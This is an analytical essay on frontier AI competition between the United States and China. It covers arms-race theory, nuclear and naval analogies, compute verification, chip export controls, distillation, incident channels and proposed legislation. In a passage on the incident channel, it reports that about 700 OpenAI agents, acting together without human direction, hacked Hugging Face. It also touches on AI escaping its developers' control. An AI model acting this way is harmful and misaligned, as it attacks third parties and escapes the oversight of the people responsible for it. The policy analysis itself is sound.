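In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed whole economies. Countries gain a lead in such technologies by adopting them widely. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's rose by only 7 percent. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. On this view, AI could determine which countries are powerful without any race in weapons.

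Scharre also relied on Wallace's spending test, which has a threshold of 10 percent growth a year. AI spending could hardly have pushed the American defence budget over that threshold. Bloomberg Government estimated that the defence department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7 percent of its budget. If that had grown tenfold by 2026, the extra $45 billion would have added about 6 percent to the 2020 budget, or roughly 1 percent a year. Applying the test to AI spending alone would make it too easy to pass, because spending on almost any new technology that starts small grows by more than 10 percent a year.

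Military budgets also exclude most spending on AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what the defence department spent on AI research in all of 2020. Scharre argued that private money makes the word "arms" less suitable, since most of it does not go into weapons. That is true, but it also makes a low military budget a poor measure of how hard two countries are competing.

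Lewis, in his essay for CEPA, objects to the effect of the phrase "arms race" on policy. People who use it usually want more spending or want to criticise whoever is in office, and they don't explain how good software makes a country stronger. He suggests judging countries by national income and market share instead. He also sees no choke point at which one country could deny AI to another, because a country with weaker chips can combine more of them or write better software. He therefore argues that trying to hold back a rival would mainly hurt a country's own companies. He points out that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

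The internet is a good comparison for how AI will spread through the economy, but not for the dangers in the race models. In those models, the first country to build frontier AI might dominate the others, or the AI might escape its developers' control. Few people expected the internet to do either, but a government that believes AI could has a reason to race.

Scharre thinks the security dilemma describes military AI better than an arms race does, and he gives speed as an example. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may have to do the same. Automated trading has caused "flash crashes" in financial markets, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Armies have no regulator who could halt a battle in the same way.

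Lamberth and Scharre see the industrial weapons of around 1900 as the closest precedent for AI. The leading military powers met more than fifteen times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on these weapons. They restricted particular uses of chemistry and engines, such as exploding bullets and submarines, but never tried to ban industry. A ban on AI would be as unworkable as a ban on industrialisation would have been, but governments might agree on narrower rules.

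### The case for the nuclear comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that most scholars agree with Scharre that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military uses of AI. The nuclear comparison is still popular because both technologies are dual-use, could cause society-wide harm, and have set great powers against each other.

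Many proposals therefore borrow from nuclear institutions. One is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Another, "Chips for Peace", is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Its members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and keep essential inputs such as advanced chips from countries that stayed out. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the agency's methods could offer AI governance.

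Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, makes a strong case that treaties, alliances, warning systems and export controls helped to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He also expects superpowers in the AI era to need investment comparable to that of the Cold War nuclear programmes.

Yet Ferguson does not think governments can build the same institutions for AI. Graphics chips, drone designs and openly available models are already widespread and easy to conceal. Software and training data are easy to falsify, so "reliable verification is nearly impossible", and inspections would invite espionage. He expects the United States and China to cooperate only on narrow problems, such as preventing AI from starting a war by accident. Ferguson owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft and has invested in many AI start-ups,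 so he would probably lose money if governments restricted the industry, but his doubts about verification are widely shared.

Nuclear institutions also took a long time to establish. Soon after the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

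If they are right, belief in a mutual catastrophe threshold came first and the main institutions followed. Supporters of similar institutions for AI would need governments to agree before any disaster has shown where the threshold is. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because policymakers can learn from it what will not work and consider ambitious plans that would otherwise sound absurd.

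### Four competitions compared

| | Battleships before 1914 | Small drones today | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival count it? | Yes | Hardly | Launchers yes, warheads only with inspections | Large data centres yes, models no |
| How long does it take to build? | About three years | Weeks, even for a new design | Years for a first weapon | Years for a data centre, weeks or months to train a model, almost no time to copy one |
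| Who owns it? | Governments | Governments, armed groups, businesses and hobbyists | Nine governments | Mostly companies |
| Does it have civilian uses? | No | Many | Reactors do, warheads do not | Most of its uses are civilian |
| How much does a lead matter? | A lot at sea, but rivals could respond | A little, and briefly | Little once both sides can retaliate | Disputed |
| Can both sides be ruined? | No | No | Yes, by use | Possibly, by building it |

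Frontier AI is dual-use and easy to copy, like drones, but it needs large, expensive facilities that are slow to build, as battleships were. Like nuclear weapons, and unlike drones or battleships, it could also lead to mutual ruin.

Private ownership of frontier AI has no close precedent in the table. Shipyards were often private, but they built battleships to order for governments. AI companies decide what to build and sell it to the public, which makes much of their progress visible. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, assume that commercial incentives will keep it visible. That assumption is weaker for models that companies use internally before release or never release.

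The size of a lead is the most disputed feature. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone so close together that none could reshape the world before the others got there. Historians of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, offer some support for this, since Soviet spies got past its security. In a study that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord concludes that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak about as fast, leaving rivals close behind. Others think the first superintelligence could decide the competition before a rival caught up.

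### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe had expected AI to fall in the dead zone, where inspections thorough enough to prove compliance reveal too much. In 2025 they argued that an IAEA for AI would fail. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's army, because nuclear technology has few uses and is kept in separate facilities. To check what an AI model can do, inspectors would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it, which could reveal both military plans and trade secrets.

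AI may also pull other weapons into the dead zone. Engineers could convert a civilian drone network into a military one in hours instead of months. An uncrewed warship needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo ship with automatic navigation and hidden missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship.

One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military AI recognisable. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware or keep them on isolated networks. The proposal's precedent is rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack and left the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Companies might join for the same reasons firms have joined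 other schemes, such as higher prices for certified goods and fear of being shut out of a market.

The cartel would help with weapons but do little to prevent a loss of control. A company could build a dangerous general-purpose model without any military purpose, and no watermark would identify it as dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel can work only if cheating brings a limited, brief advantage. It would therefore work best if the AI race is less decisive than many of its participants believe.

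### What rivals can count

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work, including Vaynman and Volpe's, overlooked ways of checking a computation without revealing it. They focus on chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. Someone can write a cyberweapon on ordinary hardware costing a few hundred dollars, but training even a moderately important AI model costs at least tens of millions.

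This partly contradicts Lewis's claim that there is no choke point. A country can use weaker chips, but it then needs more of them, and more buildings and electricity to house and power them.

Outsiders can already estimate the computing power of some AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips, and that its computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts. The site has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate combines satellite images with company statements and a model of the cooling equipment. Signs that the cooling fans were moving helped Epoch AI judge that one building was operating. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent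 check among several.

Satellite images cannot show whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Spies may sometimes find out, but a government that publishes what they learned may expose them. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that countries cannot enforce rules about AI development by watching from outside.

They rate several kinds of agreement, first as things stand and then after five years of serious work:

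| Agreement | Could countries verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The two sides disagree less than they appear to in the argument about the dead zone. Both expect AI-enabled weapons to be very hard to check, and neither thinks that rivals can check AI development today. They disagree about whether engineers can make data centres checkable. To reach their answer, Harack and colleagues assume difficult conditions, in which companies can train models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spies use AI for secret work.

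### Checking a computation without reading it

One proposed method tries to remove the trade-off between transparency and security by having a computer check compliance. Both sides can examine its code beforehand to make sure that it stores and reports only the result, which no human inspector could guarantee.

The process has four steps:

1. While a data centre works, special hardware records a short code for each set of data it uses. The code reveals nothing about the data, but nobody can later substitute different data without the code failing to match.
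2. The country under inspection takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the codes to confirm that the data are genuine.
4. They run the other side's tests on the data and report only whether the work followed the rules. The tests stay secret too, so that the country cannot design its models to pass them.

Part of this already exists. Some Nvidia chips support "confidential computing", which lets several parties run agreed code on data that the others cannot read. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic examined one another's code and ran it on private data. He thinks such methods are probably good enough for commercial models, but he does not trust the current versions to keep state secrets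 from American or Chinese hackers, since nobody designed them for that.

When the stakes are higher, engineers could build checking devices into new chips or attach them to the cables between computers. New chips would take several years to design and spread, and rivals could not look inside a finished chip without destroying it. Devices on the cables can use older, simpler parts that both sides could make together, perhaps within months, but nobody yet knows how much it would cost to install them everywhere.

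Human inspectors would still have to confirm that the hardware was what a country said it was. A visitor to a data centre sees racks and cables, which reveal far less than a missile factory does. The larger problem is that there are millions of AI chips, too many to inspect often. Armed forces may also refuse to say where their chips are.

Other researchers reach similar conclusions but stress the work that remains. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, says that countries need significant research progress before they can check large-scale AI work with confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking many agreements is likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon, provided that they have the political will and the monitored countries participate to some extent. But it also finds that the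 vast majority of methods are still years from use.

Timing may therefore matter more than feasibility. Five years of work beginning in 2025 would finish in 2030. Vaynman and Volpe expected artificial general intelligence in the early to mid-2030s, which would leave a little time. Brundage, writing in the same collection, expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If he is closer to right, governments would have to rely on existing tools when they negotiate, and these are much better for counting buildings than for checking what happens inside them.

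### Cheaper models and copied ones

Counting data centres works only while dangerous AI needs large ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) puts the factor at about 13. These figures are for using AI, not training it, and partly reflect cheaper hardware. But training has become more efficient too. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

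Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. A secret project could use at most the other 50,000. If a dangerous model needs all million chips today, the project could not build it until the computing required had fallen to a twentieth of today's level. That would take a little over three years at the nine-month rate. If requirements fell tenfold a year, as in the steeper price estimates, it would take about sixteen months.

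How hard the inspectors' job is depends on what they are trying to prevent. If the danger is that a rival will pull ahead, a hidden project with 5 percent of the chips is not much of a threat, because the open projects will have advanced in the meantime. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a limit based on large data centres only delays it. A better algorithm could also let a small project overtake a large one, and inspectors could not foresee this by counting chips.

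Cheap AI models already run on ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best openly available models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful of these chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement that exempted them would be much simpler to run but would not cover a good deal of AI work.

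Copying also weakens the data-centre reply. Once a company has trained a model, others can run it with far less computing than the training took. Developers released open equivalents of OpenAI's early models GPT-3 and DALL·E 14 and 15 months after the originals. Meta tried to limit who could use its LLaMA model, but someone leaked it online. Rivals can also copy a model without stealing it by training their own model on its answers to many questions, a method called distillation. Satellites and chip counts cannot reveal this, because the answers leave the data centre in the same way as any customer's.

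A copier mostly learns what the leader's model can already do, so distillation alone is unlikely to put anyone ahead. It shortens the lead, which in the race models makes restraint easier for the main rivals. But copying may also spread a dangerous ability to dozens of countries and many private groups soon after the leaders develop it, as happened with armed drones once China and Turkey were selling them. An agreement between two governments would not be enough to control the ability.

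### Which race at which stage

AI development most resembles the competition in battleships in its need for chips and data centres. The facilities are expensive, take years to finish and are hard to hide, and a few suppliers control the equipment. Two governments could agree to limit their total computing power much as the naval powers limited tonnage, and each could detect a large violation before the violator gained much from it. Like the naval powers, they would be tempted to compete in whatever the treaty left out, which in AI would be better algorithms.

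Research and training inside data centres are more like the warheads of the 1970s, which satellites could not count. If hidden progress in AI could give one country a decisive lead, it would be more dangerous than hidden warheads were.

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies skip precautions. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but companies and governments that fear losing have a reason to hide their progress.

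Once a company releases a model or someone copies it, the competition resembles the one in drones. The technology is cheap, civilian and military users share it, and its owners improve it within weeks. Export controls can slow its spread only while few suppliers can offer an equivalent. Competition over AI in weapons is similar, and even people who are optimistic about verification expect little from it there. Governments may still be able to regulate features that others can observe. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, with or without AI, because outsiders cannot see which ones carry it and the software can change as soon as an inspector leaves.

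Frontier AI competition is most like nuclear competition when a system might be powerful enough to escape control and ruin the winner as well as the loser. But fear of that outcome would have to keep competitors from building the system, and in the Cold War the threat of mutual destruction was least effective at restraining the building of weapons.

The same ability can pass through several of these stages in a year or two. It first appears in a few data centres that a rival can count, and later runs on hardware that nobody can count. Governments have the best chance of limiting an ability before anyone has trained a model that has it, but that is also when they have the least evidence that it is dangerous.

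## What restrains frontier AI competition now

No treaty limits how fast companies may develop frontier AI, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would. Some of the pressures that acted on older races remain, such as the cost of computing and American controls on chips, which can slow development. Most of what the United States and China have agreed to would only help them respond to an accident.

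### Spending that earns some of its money back

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years, though some of these are unrelated to AI. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in because of the AI boom.

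Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

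A company that trains a better AI model can sell it, and the income helps to pay for the next one. Britain and Germany paid for their battleships, which earned no income, with taxes and loans, and each finished ship added the cost of a crew and fuel to the next year's budget.

Richardson's equations give an idea of how much this matters. In the calm example, with fatigue of 0.3 and reaction of 0.2, two rivals settled at 50 units each. If sales covered a quarter of the burden and fatigue fell in proportion, to 0.225, they would settle at 200 units each. If sales covered more than a third, fatigue would drop below 0.2 and the race would never settle. This calculation oversimplifies by treating money as the only source of fatigue, but it shows why high costs restrain AI less than they restrained navies.

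Cost can still stop a company if its investors lose confidence, much as falling rubber income led Brazil to give up its third dreadnought. Until then, spending commitments discourage a pause, because a company that paused would still owe money for the data centres it had ordered and would have less income to pay for them. In 1922, by contrast, the United States could write off more than $330 million of unfinished warships because no navy depended on selling them.

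### Chip controls and rented computers

The United States restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines that make them. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, it eased exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 as relations improved around a May 2026 summit in Beijing, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. Each country could hurt the other's industry, so fear of economic retaliation may have limited the chip controls.

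A report on the Senate Banking Committee's website attacks President Trump for approving the Nvidia sales despite the concerns of senior national security officials. So far Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks they are trying to build their own chips instead and are "probably many years behind" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

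Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, is meant to close this loophole. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Five days later, the United States put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, linked one of these companies to Alibaba.

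The controls did not stop Chinese companies from catching up. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (September 2026), Lim and Kok still placed China only slightly behind. But Chinese developers can rent the chips they are not allowed to buy, so their progress is weak evidence about whether a chip shortage would slow them.

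The best evidence that losing overseas chips would slow Chinese developers comes from the companies themselves. Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Companies that want the rule changed have a reason to exaggerate, but the figure is plausible. Lamberth and Scharre reported that the computing needed for image classifiers halved every nine months. At that rate, a developer that lost half its computing power would reach the same standard about nine months late. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, the delay would be under four months.

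Such delays would slow only one side, giving American companies a longer lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a longer lead makes it easier for the leader to pause but harder to persuade the follower to do so. The controls also complicate diplomacy. Loosening them was one of Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips among the disputes that remained after the November meeting. Congress was considering stricter controls in early December as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

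### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer make up for some of the computing power it lacks. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless.

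Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

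The disagreement affects what a crackdown on distillation could achieve. If the American official is right, it could widen the gap without further limits on chips. If the other two are right, Chinese companies would lose a shortcut but keep most of their progress. All the sources were anonymous, and both governments have an interest in their own version, so the second account, which claims less, is safer to rely on.

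### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. At a briefing, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it was part of their trade talks (Wallstreetcn, 2026). Economic officials are therefore leading the discussion, so whether it continues may depend on the state of trade relations.

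Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. The two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, promised another session in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

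In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy between rivals and may prevent an accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power.

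The channel might be useful after an incident like one that July, when about 700 OpenAI agents, working together without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar attack hit a Chinese company or ministry, Beijing might take it for an American operation, and a quick message could correct the mistake. The channel would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The company responsible would probably know what had happened before its government did, but Lim and Kok note that the proposed system does not yet involve the private sector.

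Earlier lines of communication between the American and Chinese governments have been unreliable. When American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the new channel because it does not require the two sides to trust each other first. They would only need to recognise a shared vulnerability, then agree on contact points and how to classify incidents.

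Before the November round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have come closer to restraining corner-cutting than the agreement he described afterwards. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for joint efforts against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Neither account mentions testing methods or a working incident channel.

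| Measure | What it commits the governments to | What it could restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | A shared statement | Use |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Further talks | Nothing directly |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Setting up the channel, with no penalty for staying silent | Escalation after an accident |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected in November 2026) | Nothing yet | Corner-cutting, if they adopt the methods |
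| Human involvement in military AI decisions (November 2026) | A spoken understanding, as Bessent describes it | Some uses |

Bessent described the military understanding at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only major operations. The difference is large, because a drone that picks its own target in an ongoing battle would fall under only the first description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Even a clear rule would be as hard to check as a ban on autonomous weapons.

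The understanding does not oblige either army to adopt AI more slowly. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling American national security agencies to speed up their use of AI while keeping the systems controllable and accountability clear, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

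### Companies that say they would slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Eleven days later he and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His remark weakens the usual defence of companies in a race, that none of them can risk holding back.

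Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check one another's compliance, and after that a global system of alerts. The United States and China have instead begun with the alerts, which require the least of them.

Others in the industry disagree with Amodei and Altman. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did so that same week, and Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an openly available Chinese model. Roytburg adds that rich companies can most easily meet requirements for extensive testing and a coordinated pace. That gives Anthropic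 and OpenAI a commercial reason to want such rules, although it does not make the danger less real.

Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production, because customers then pay more or get less. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

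A company may slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, but in the race models unilateral restraint is the hardest kind to sustain. Talking is one of the easiest ways for rivals to reassure each other. If companies respond to the suit by saying less, they will have to judge one another by their releases, which reveal little about the models they keep private. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could settle which conversations about safety are lawful.

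The Trump administration has told the companies to restrain themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible and that laboratories could slow their work whenever they liked, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will meet again on AI safety in Shenzhen in two months"). Any single company can slow down, but that freedom does not help one that expects its customers to move to a faster rival.

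### Bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further (described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026), but none of the four is law.

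| Proposal | What sets it apart | Stage it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Release of models judged dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Development and release |
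| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaws superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced development | Development |

Requiring approval before release would discourage companies from skipping tests, but it would not by itself slow work inside a laboratory, because a company could keep training stronger models and using them for its own research while it waited. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting evaluators see models that the public does not. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

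The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Hendrycks and Khoja would defend a similar red line by threatening sabotage, but with a law, the United States could enforce it only on companies it can reach.

Trump opposes new limits on AI. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. He said China took the same position. Hours later, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

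### The race as an argument against regulation

Trump had also said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Two months earlier, OpenAI had warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google had also described a global competition and said that policy would determine the outcome.

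Abiri tests three assumptions behind the argument. His evidence is strongest on the first, that speed produces a lasting lead. The gap shrank from nine percent to two, which suggests that a lead of a few months gained by dropping safety rules would soon disappear. But figures from ordinary models will not persuade anyone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the contest at once.

The second assumption is that regulation slows companies down. Abiri answers that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and points to carmakers, which developed better products under environmental standards. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. If he is right that good rules barely delay companies, such rules can reduce corner-cutting but will do little to slow the race.

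The third assumption is that a lead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri argues that such a lead gives rivals and criminals the same dangerous tools, since models spread quickly, and encourages companies to deploy systems they cannot control. These dangers are the shared harm in the RAND model, and they count against deregulation even if the other two assumptions are correct.

The same fears can support the opposite policy. In the essay where he called for a slowdown, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Anyone who holds both views has to want either an American lead large enough to leave time for safety work or an agreement that slows China too. In November, Bessent said instead that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

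In Caixin after the Shenzhen summit, Abiri welcomed the incident channel but observed that it works only after something has gone wrong. He proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.
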